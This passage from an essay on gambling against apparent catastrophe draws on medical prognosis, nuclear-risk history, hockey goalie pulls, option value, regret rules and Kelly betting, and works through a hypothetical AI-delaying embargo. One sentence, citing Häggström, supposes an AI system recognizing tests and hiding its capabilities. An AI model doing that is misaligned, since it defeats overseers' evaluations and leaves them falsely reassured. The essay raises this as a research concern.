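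That study, *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders et al., 2024), tried to estimate what would have happened to 90 patients who died after doctors withdrew life support, half of them within about five days of the injury. It used facts such as age and severity of injury to calculate each patient's probability of having support withdrawn, then matched 80 of the 90 with patients who had a similar probability but stayed on life support. Of the 56 comparison patients whose condition was known at six months, 31 had died. More than 30% of the survivors, or roughly one in seven of the 56, had recovered at least partial independence.

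So death was the most likely outcome, as the doctors had thought, but it was much less certain than it became once support was withdrawn. The estimate may be too optimistic. Matching can only use what the database recorded, and a doctor at the bedside may have noticed signs of a worse outlook that were not in the data. Ten patients had no match, and everyone in the oldest and most badly injured group died within a week. Among the matched patients most likely to have support withdrawn, nobody had regained partial independence at six months, though a few had by twelve.

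The delay in that last group matters because many decisions come so early. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes a later single-hospital study that followed patients for two years. More than a third of those who were fully dependent at three months had regained at least partial independence by the end. The lead researcher, Shawn Eagle, says patients who recover well often don't start following commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, while withdrawal often happens within three days. He also says withdrawal is sometimes the right decision.

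Other evidence supports the same conclusion. UMEM Educational Pearls summarises a study in which 109 brain haemorrhage patients received full support. About 20% died within 30 days, whereas a standard score had predicted about 50%. However, the study excluded patients who already had do-not-resuscitate orders, and they were probably sicker.

Pessimistic forecasts are sometimes right. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a centre where doctors usually observed cardiac arrest patients for at least seven days and combined several tests before giving a prognosis. They kept some patients alive despite poor results and followed them for a long time, and none made an unexpected late recovery. The doctors could tell that the forecast was right for these patients because they had kept them alive.

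Doctors can learn this way because they have thousands of patients. A government deciding whether to start a war has only one case, so it can't handle some cases differently and compare the results. The nearest substitute is to wait, when waiting does little harm. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* notes that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before withdrawing treatment, because early prognosis is so uncertain.

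### What survival proves

The world refused preventive war and survived, but that alone does not show that the pessimists were wrong. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* comes close to concluding that they were, based on almost 70 years without nuclear use, and finds the fear of nuclear weapons out of proportion to the threat.

A disaster with a 40% chance of happening usually doesn't happen. Suppose the chance that a nuclear weapon explodes in war or by accident is 5% a year. The chance of at least one explosion over ten years is then about 40%. That would be a very serious risk, yet the most likely result is a decade without an explosion, after which people dismiss those who worried. The table gives the chance of no disaster at several constant levels of risk.

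| Annual chance of an explosion | Chance of none in 10 years | Chance of none in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 45% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.02% |
| 37% | 1% | practically zero |

Snow's prediction requires the odds in the last row, since a 99% chance of an explosion within ten years implies an annual chance of about 37%. A decade without a disaster is strong evidence against that figure but weak evidence against 5%. Eight such decades are strong evidence against a constant 5% but weak evidence against 1%, and even 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of disaster over a century. The risk also varied, so a low average could hide a few very dangerous years.

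Survival therefore counts most strongly against extreme pessimism, which is also the view that supports gambling. Suppose someone in 1950 was unsure whether peace had a 5% or a 60% chance of lasting, and thought the two equally likely. After peace has held, the odds favour the 60% view by 12 to 1. That is good evidence that an attack in 1950 would have been a mistake, but not that the danger was small. The pessimists' warnings may also have helped keep the peace by prompting precautions.

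The problem that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider analysis, that only survivors can look back, weakens this evidence further. Imagine a pessimist who gave nuclear war a 60% chance and an optimist who gave it 5%. Peace was 2.4 times as likely on the optimist's view, and normally that is how far the evidence should shift the odds. If a war would have killed everyone, then anyone able to ask the question would see peace on either view, and by this reasoning the evidence counts for nothing. If it would have killed half of humanity, the factor is about 1.7. (Some philosophers reject the correction because they give more weight to possible worlds with more people in them, which restores the full 2.4.)

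This excuse doesn't apply to Snow's forecast, because if a few bombs had gone off, billions of people would have survived to confirm it. It doesn't fully apply to the Cold War either, because a nuclear war in the 1950s would probably have left many survivors. It applies most strongly to forecasts of complete extinction, and survival is also the weakest test of those forecasts.

The cases of Japan and Germany are also flawed as evidence because people remember them for ending so badly. Suppose that out of 100 gambles taken in fear of disaster, 70 worked and 30 failed. If historians cover 90% of the failures and 10% of the successes, a reader will find 27 failures and 7 successes and conclude that such gambles fail about 80% of the time. Nobody knows the real proportions. A fair count would also have to include leaders who expected disaster, held back and were proved right. *Historical Trends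 on Preemption* assumes that Hitler's Germany should have faced a preventive war, and a list of such cases would make caution look like the usual mistake.

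## Choosing between gambling, waiting and refusing

Most of the corrections so far make a gamble look worse, and a person who applies all of them may end up refusing every drastic plan, which can also be a serious mistake. In the running example, somebody who refuses when p really is 2% lowers the chance of success by 3.9 percentage points. If failure means all eight billion people die, refusing leads to about 310 million more deaths on average. Few people will blame the person who refused, because nobody can point to the people the plan would have saved.

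### Hockey teams that gamble too late

Ice hockey coaches make this mistake regularly, even though they have good data and strong reasons to win. A team that is losing near the end of a game can replace its goalie with a sixth attacker, leaving its net empty. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) calculated when a coach should do this, using scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season. With both goalies on the ice, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When one team removes its goalie, its chance rises to 1.97%, but its opponent's rises to 4.30%.

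Removing the goalie therefore loses goals on average. But losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, so a trailing team loses little by conceding another. At these scoring rates, a team one goal down with a minute left has about a 4% chance of scoring the next goal if it keeps its goalie and about a 10% chance if it removes him.

Asness and Brown found the best moment by working backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps, in each of which either team or neither may score. At each step, they compared the league points a team could expect from removing its goalie now with those it could expect from waiting, assuming that it made the best choice at every later step. A team that is one goal down should remove its goalie with 6:10 left, and a team that is two down should do so with 13:00 left. Over an 82-game season, a team that followed this advice would earn about four more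 league points than one that never removed its goalie. Four more points would have put either of two teams into the playoffs that year.

NHL coaches whose teams were behind used to wait until about the last minute to pull the goalie. The Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* reports that the average time left when they did so rose from 1:13 in 2013–14 to 1:37 in 2021. Over the same period, the share of one-goal deficits that teams erased with the goalie off rose from 13.5% to 18.1%. A column on the NHL's website, *Coaches Room difficulty of protecting leads*, now says the right moment is with two and a half minutes left. Empty-net goals also rose from 2.4% of all goals in 2005–06 to 7.0% early in the 2024–25 season, according to Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL*.

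The case for acting earlier doesn't depend on precise figures. An early draft by Asness and Brown used scoring rates for the empty-net period that were about 40% too low, and correcting them moved the best time to pull the goalie only from 5:40 to 6:10 left. If a team's scoring chance with a sixth attacker were a quarter below their figure, the best time would still be about four minutes left. Waiting until the last minute would make sense only if that chance were 60% lower. Other models give times from about a minute and a half to eight minutes, all earlier than coaches usually acted.

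Asness and Brown suggest that coaches wait because they want to look competent. Everyone will criticize a coach who removes the goalie with ten minutes left and loses 5–0, while one who loses 2–1 in the usual way can say his team was unlucky. An official who turns down a drastic plan may have the same motive. One test is whether they would still refuse if nobody could blame them for the result.

However, a coach has advantages that a person trying to prevent a catastrophe lacks. He can estimate p well from the score and the time left, and he can judge how well the gamble works from thousands of minutes of play. He alone decides for his team, and he can send the goalie back as soon as the team ties the game. If the gamble fails, the next game starts at 0–0. Asness and Brown note that even investors lack this kind of repetition and have to carry their losses forward. The hockey example shows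 that experts can be too timid about a gamble whose odds they could know, but it doesn't show how often people are too timid when they have to guess the odds.

### What waiting is worth

A person who refuses a gamble today can sometimes still take it later. The person in the earlier example is 80% confident that p is 2% and otherwise thinks it is 40%, so gambling now loses 0.28 points on average. If they could first find out which figure is right, they would gamble only if it were 2%. They would gain 3.9 points in 80% of cases and lose nothing in the rest, for an average gain of 3.1 points.

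Economists call this gain quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and there is something to learn by waiting. Economists developed the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares it with later work on companies that can postpone an investment.

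Delay usually makes a rescue harder, but this person would still gain about 0.8 points by waiting even if it cut the rescue chance from 5% to 2%. Waiting stops being worthwhile only when r falls below about 1%, because the gamble then loses even if p is 2%. The evidence doesn't have to be very reliable either. A test that was right 80% of the time would be worth 1.8 points, and one that was right 60% of the time would still be worth half a point.

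A more confident pessimist has less to gain by waiting. Somebody who is 95% sure that p is 2%, and thinks it is otherwise 40%, gains 2.9 points by gambling now and 3.7 by finding out p first. If they would lose the chance to gamble when the evidence came late, they should wait only if they think it is at least 77% likely to arrive in time. Even if it is certain to arrive in time, they should not wait if the delay would cut r from 5% to less than about 4.1%.

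The evidence may also never arrive. The clearest proof that p was low could be the catastrophe itself, and a person who waits for that has refused the gamble. It helps to set a deadline and decide beforehand what to do if nothing has changed by then. Given the beliefs above, the first person should then refuse, and the second should gamble if the plan can still work.

Tests of AI systems may be less informative than they seem. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a system will meet after release. A system might also recognize a test and hide what it can do. If so, it could keep passing tests however dangerous it was, and waiting longer would only add to the false reassurance.

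In Bostrom's analysis of superintelligence, launching is the gamble, and waiting has a limited role. In one model, the developers don't know whether the risk of catastrophe is as low as 1% or as high as 99%. They run tests as safety work reduces the risk, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. The best policy is to launch soon after a run of passes and to keep working after failures. This usually means a short delay, often of no more than a year or two when the initial risk isn't high. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

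Waiting also does harm in his model, because about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a successful launch might have saved many of them, though a failed one would have killed everybody. During a pause, work may also move to less careful developers, and computer hardware may keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous jump when the pause ends. If people decide that an early pause was pointless, they may refuse a later one that they need. Anyone who recommends waiting therefore has to estimate its chances of rescue and of damage too.

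### When no single estimate of p seems right

Some people can't honestly give a single figure for p, or even odds for several figures, only a range. They could choose the option with the smaller worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available one would have. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) credits this measure to Savage's work in 1951. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) concentrates on minimizing worst-case regret in public policy, where credible assumptions often leave a policy's effects uncertain.

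Suppose p lies between 0 and 15%. The worst case for refusing is p = 0, where it forgoes 5 points, and the worst case for gambling is p = 15%, where it loses 3.25. The rule therefore favours the gamble. If p may be as high as 40%, gambling could lose 17 points while refusing would still forgo at most 5, so the rule favours refusal.

The answer changes when the top of the range passes 18.2%, twice the break-even point. In this problem the gain falls in a straight line as p rises, so the smallest-regret rule amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with the break-even point. A person who follows this rule acts as if p were at the midpoint, even if they claim to have no idea what p is, and their answer depends almost entirely on the range they choose.

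The rule also doesn't account for how likely each value in the range is. The person who is 95% sure that p is 2% gains 2.9 points on average by gambling now, but under the rule they must refuse because they would lose 17 points if p were 40%. They would have to refuse even if they thought there was only a one in a million chance that p was 40%.

Two other rules each depend entirely on one end of the range. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case, and the maximax rule picks the one with the most favorable best case.

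| Rule | Value of p that decides | If p is 0–15% | If p is 0–40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Lowest | Gamble | Gamble |
| Smallest worst-case regret | Midpoint | Gamble | Refuse |
| Maximax | Highest | Refuse | Refuse |

Maximin, which judges each option by its worst case, is known for caution, but here it means taking an enormous risk whenever the estimated range for the chance of success without the gamble includes zero. If success is impossible without the gamble, a 5% chance is the best available. Following the optimist's rule, which judges each option by its best case, means leaving things alone.

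Choosing by lottery can reduce the largest regret further. If p is between 0 and 40%, taking the gamble with a probability of 23% limits the regret to 3.9 points in either worst case. A health service could do something similar by giving a new treatment to 23% of its patients and watching the results. But an irreversible gamble with humanity's survival can't be limited to 23% of people, and few would want to decide it by lottery.

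It is more useful to ask how much weight to give values of p above the break-even point. Someone who can't say whether p is 3% or 6% may still be fairly sure it isn't 30%, which is enough to accept the gamble in the running example.

### Overestimating a real advantage

Gamblers have a well-developed theory of what happens to people who misjudge their odds. The Kelly rule, from 1956, gives the share of their money that bettors should stake on each of a long series of favourable bets for the fastest long-run growth. For a simple bet, the share is the edge (the average profit per dollar staked) divided by the odds. A 57% chance of winning an even-money bet gives an edge of 14%, so the bettor should stake 14% of their money. Ziemba (2016) notes in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* that doubling the edge doubles the stake.

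Suppose the bettor thinks the chance of winning is 64%. The edge then seems to be 28%, so they stake twice as much as they should. The table shows how much money they have after 700 bets if they win exactly 57% of them.

| Share staked each time | Money after 700 bets, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| 7% (half the right amount) | about 170 |
| 14% (the right amount) | about 975 |
| 28% (twice the right amount) | about 0.7 |

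The bettor who stakes 28% loses money despite having an advantage in every bet, because large losses shrink the sum available for later bets. In *Kelly Criterion*, the blogger Zvi (2018) treats the Kelly amount as an upper limit and recommends staking 25–50% of it. In a simulation that Ziemba describes, a bettor who always had a 14% edge and staked the full Kelly amount still turned $1,000 into $18 in the worst of 1,000 runs. Halving the stakes raised the worst result to $145.

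This suggests that when people are unsure of their advantage, they should act as if it were smaller. The running gamble has a similar imbalance, since wrongly taking it can do much more harm than wrongly refusing it.

But the Kelly rule tells people how much to stake, and a drastic plan often can't be scaled up or down. The rule also assumes that people can bet many times and that money they don't stake is safe. Advice never to bet everything makes sense at a casino, where a bettor who sits out a round keeps their money. A pessimist who refuses a gamble at p = 2% still faces a 98% chance of catastrophe, so everything is at risk whether they gamble or not.

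Repeated gambles need a different calculation. Suppose people take the running gamble repeatedly, and each time it independently rescues 5% of the situations that would now fail and wrecks half of those that would now succeed. Starting from p = 2%, the chance of success rises to 5.9%, then 7.7%, then 8.4%. Starting from 30%, it falls to 18.5%, then 13.3%, then 11.0%. Both sequences approach the break-even point of 9.1%. A first gamble can therefore be a good idea without justifying a long series.

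A limit on acceptable risk also has to cover the whole series of gambles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in order to develop AI. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases.

### Judging an invented plan

A hypothetical country is the only maker of a machine that every advanced chip factory needs. Some of its officials expect AI to destroy humanity. They want to stop all exports and repairs overnight, without telling their allies, to delay AI development by several years. They define success as humanity avoiding both extinction and a permanent loss of control.

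They put p, the chance that things go well without the plan, at 2%. They think the delay would give safety researchers enough time to rescue 20% of the situations that would otherwise fail, and that the trade dispute would wreck 10% of those that would otherwise go well. On these figures, the plan raises the chance of a good outcome by 19.4 percentage points, and it would be worth carrying out even if p were 60%.

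An adviser first checks whether the 2% allows for errors in the argument behind it, and it doesn't. The officials are 80% confident in that argument and think p would be 40% if it were wrong, so p rises to 9.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40%). The increase barely matters, because the plan still seems twice as likely to rescue a bad situation as to wreck a good one.

The rescue chance is more doubtful, because the officials picked this plan for looking best and their 20% is a first guess. The adviser thinks drastic plans typically rescue about 1% of failing situations and gives the officials' estimate a weight of 20%. This lowers r to 4.8% and the plan's gain to 3.4 points.

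Next the adviser asks how humanity would most likely have succeeded without the plan. The officials say governments would have agreed on limits and enforced them together. A surprise embargo by an ally could easily ruin that cooperation. They now estimate that the plan would wreck 20% of the good situations if their argument is right, but 70% if it is wrong. Most of the good situations occur in the second case, so d is about 62%, and the plan loses 1.6 points.

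The adviser also finds that two other governments could have held up the chip industry in a similar way and decided not to. They may have been thinking mainly about trade, so this is weak evidence against the officials' argument. Still, the officials raise their estimate of the chance that the argument is wrong from 20% to 30%.

| After correcting | p | r | d | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
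| Nothing | 2% | 20% | 10% | +19.4 |
| Errors in the argument | 9.6% | 20% | 10% | +17.1 |
| The choice of the best-looking plan | 9.6% | 4.8% | 10% | +3.4 |
| Damage to other hopes | 9.6% | 4.8% | 62% | −1.6 |
| Other governments' refusals | 13.4% | 4.8% | 65% | −4.5 |

All of these inputs are rough, so the adviser checks how wrong they would have to be to change the verdict. The 40% is the least certain, and it would have to be below about 20% to do so.

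The officials can also wait. Suppose they will learn within a year whether governments are serious about joint limits, and that this will settle whether their argument was right. By then chip factories will have stored spare parts, which lowers r to 4%. Waiting, and acting only if the argument was right, gains about 2.5 points. If the answer has only an even chance of coming in time, waiting gains about 1.2 points. The officials should therefore refuse for now and keep the option open.

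Changes to the plan could make it worth carrying out immediately:

- Smaller damage: d would have to fall from 65% to below about 31%. Telling allies in advance would help, as would exempting repairs that hospitals and power companies depend on.
- Reversibility: if the officials could notice the harm and undo half of it, the plan would almost break even. They can resume exports in a day, but rebuilding trust takes longer.
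- A tested rescue chance: r would have to be above 10%. The officials could check how many spare parts the factories hold, and ask outside engineers how quickly a rival could copy the machine.
- Agreement among those affected: if other governments helped to design the embargo, it would be much less likely to wreck their cooperation. They might also know of flaws that the officials have missed.

Agreement also matters because the officials would be risking billions of lives that aren't theirs, which the calculation leaves out. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent can be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger ones. The officials may therefore want a gamble that is bad for everyone else.

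Häggström admits that giving every person a veto would prohibit almost any large project, but he wants democratic consent before anyone takes a risk on this scale. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anybody builds superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent. Bostrom has said he would not argue that the paper's focus on people now alive is the correct moral view. A worldwide poll is hardly practical for an embargo that depends on surprise, although the officials could give up the surprise.

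Suppose they do, and several governments agree to a one-year halt that ends automatically unless they renew it. The officials now estimate that the plan would wreck 5% of the good situations if their argument is right and 15% if it is wrong. With r still at 4.8%, acting now gains 2.3 points. The warning lets factories stock up, which lowers r, but the plan is worth carrying out as long as r stays above about 2.2%. Waiting a year for the evidence would gain 2.7 points if it were certain to arrive in time. If r stays at 4.8%, the officials should go ahead unless they are at least about 86% sure that the evidence will come before they lose the chance to act.
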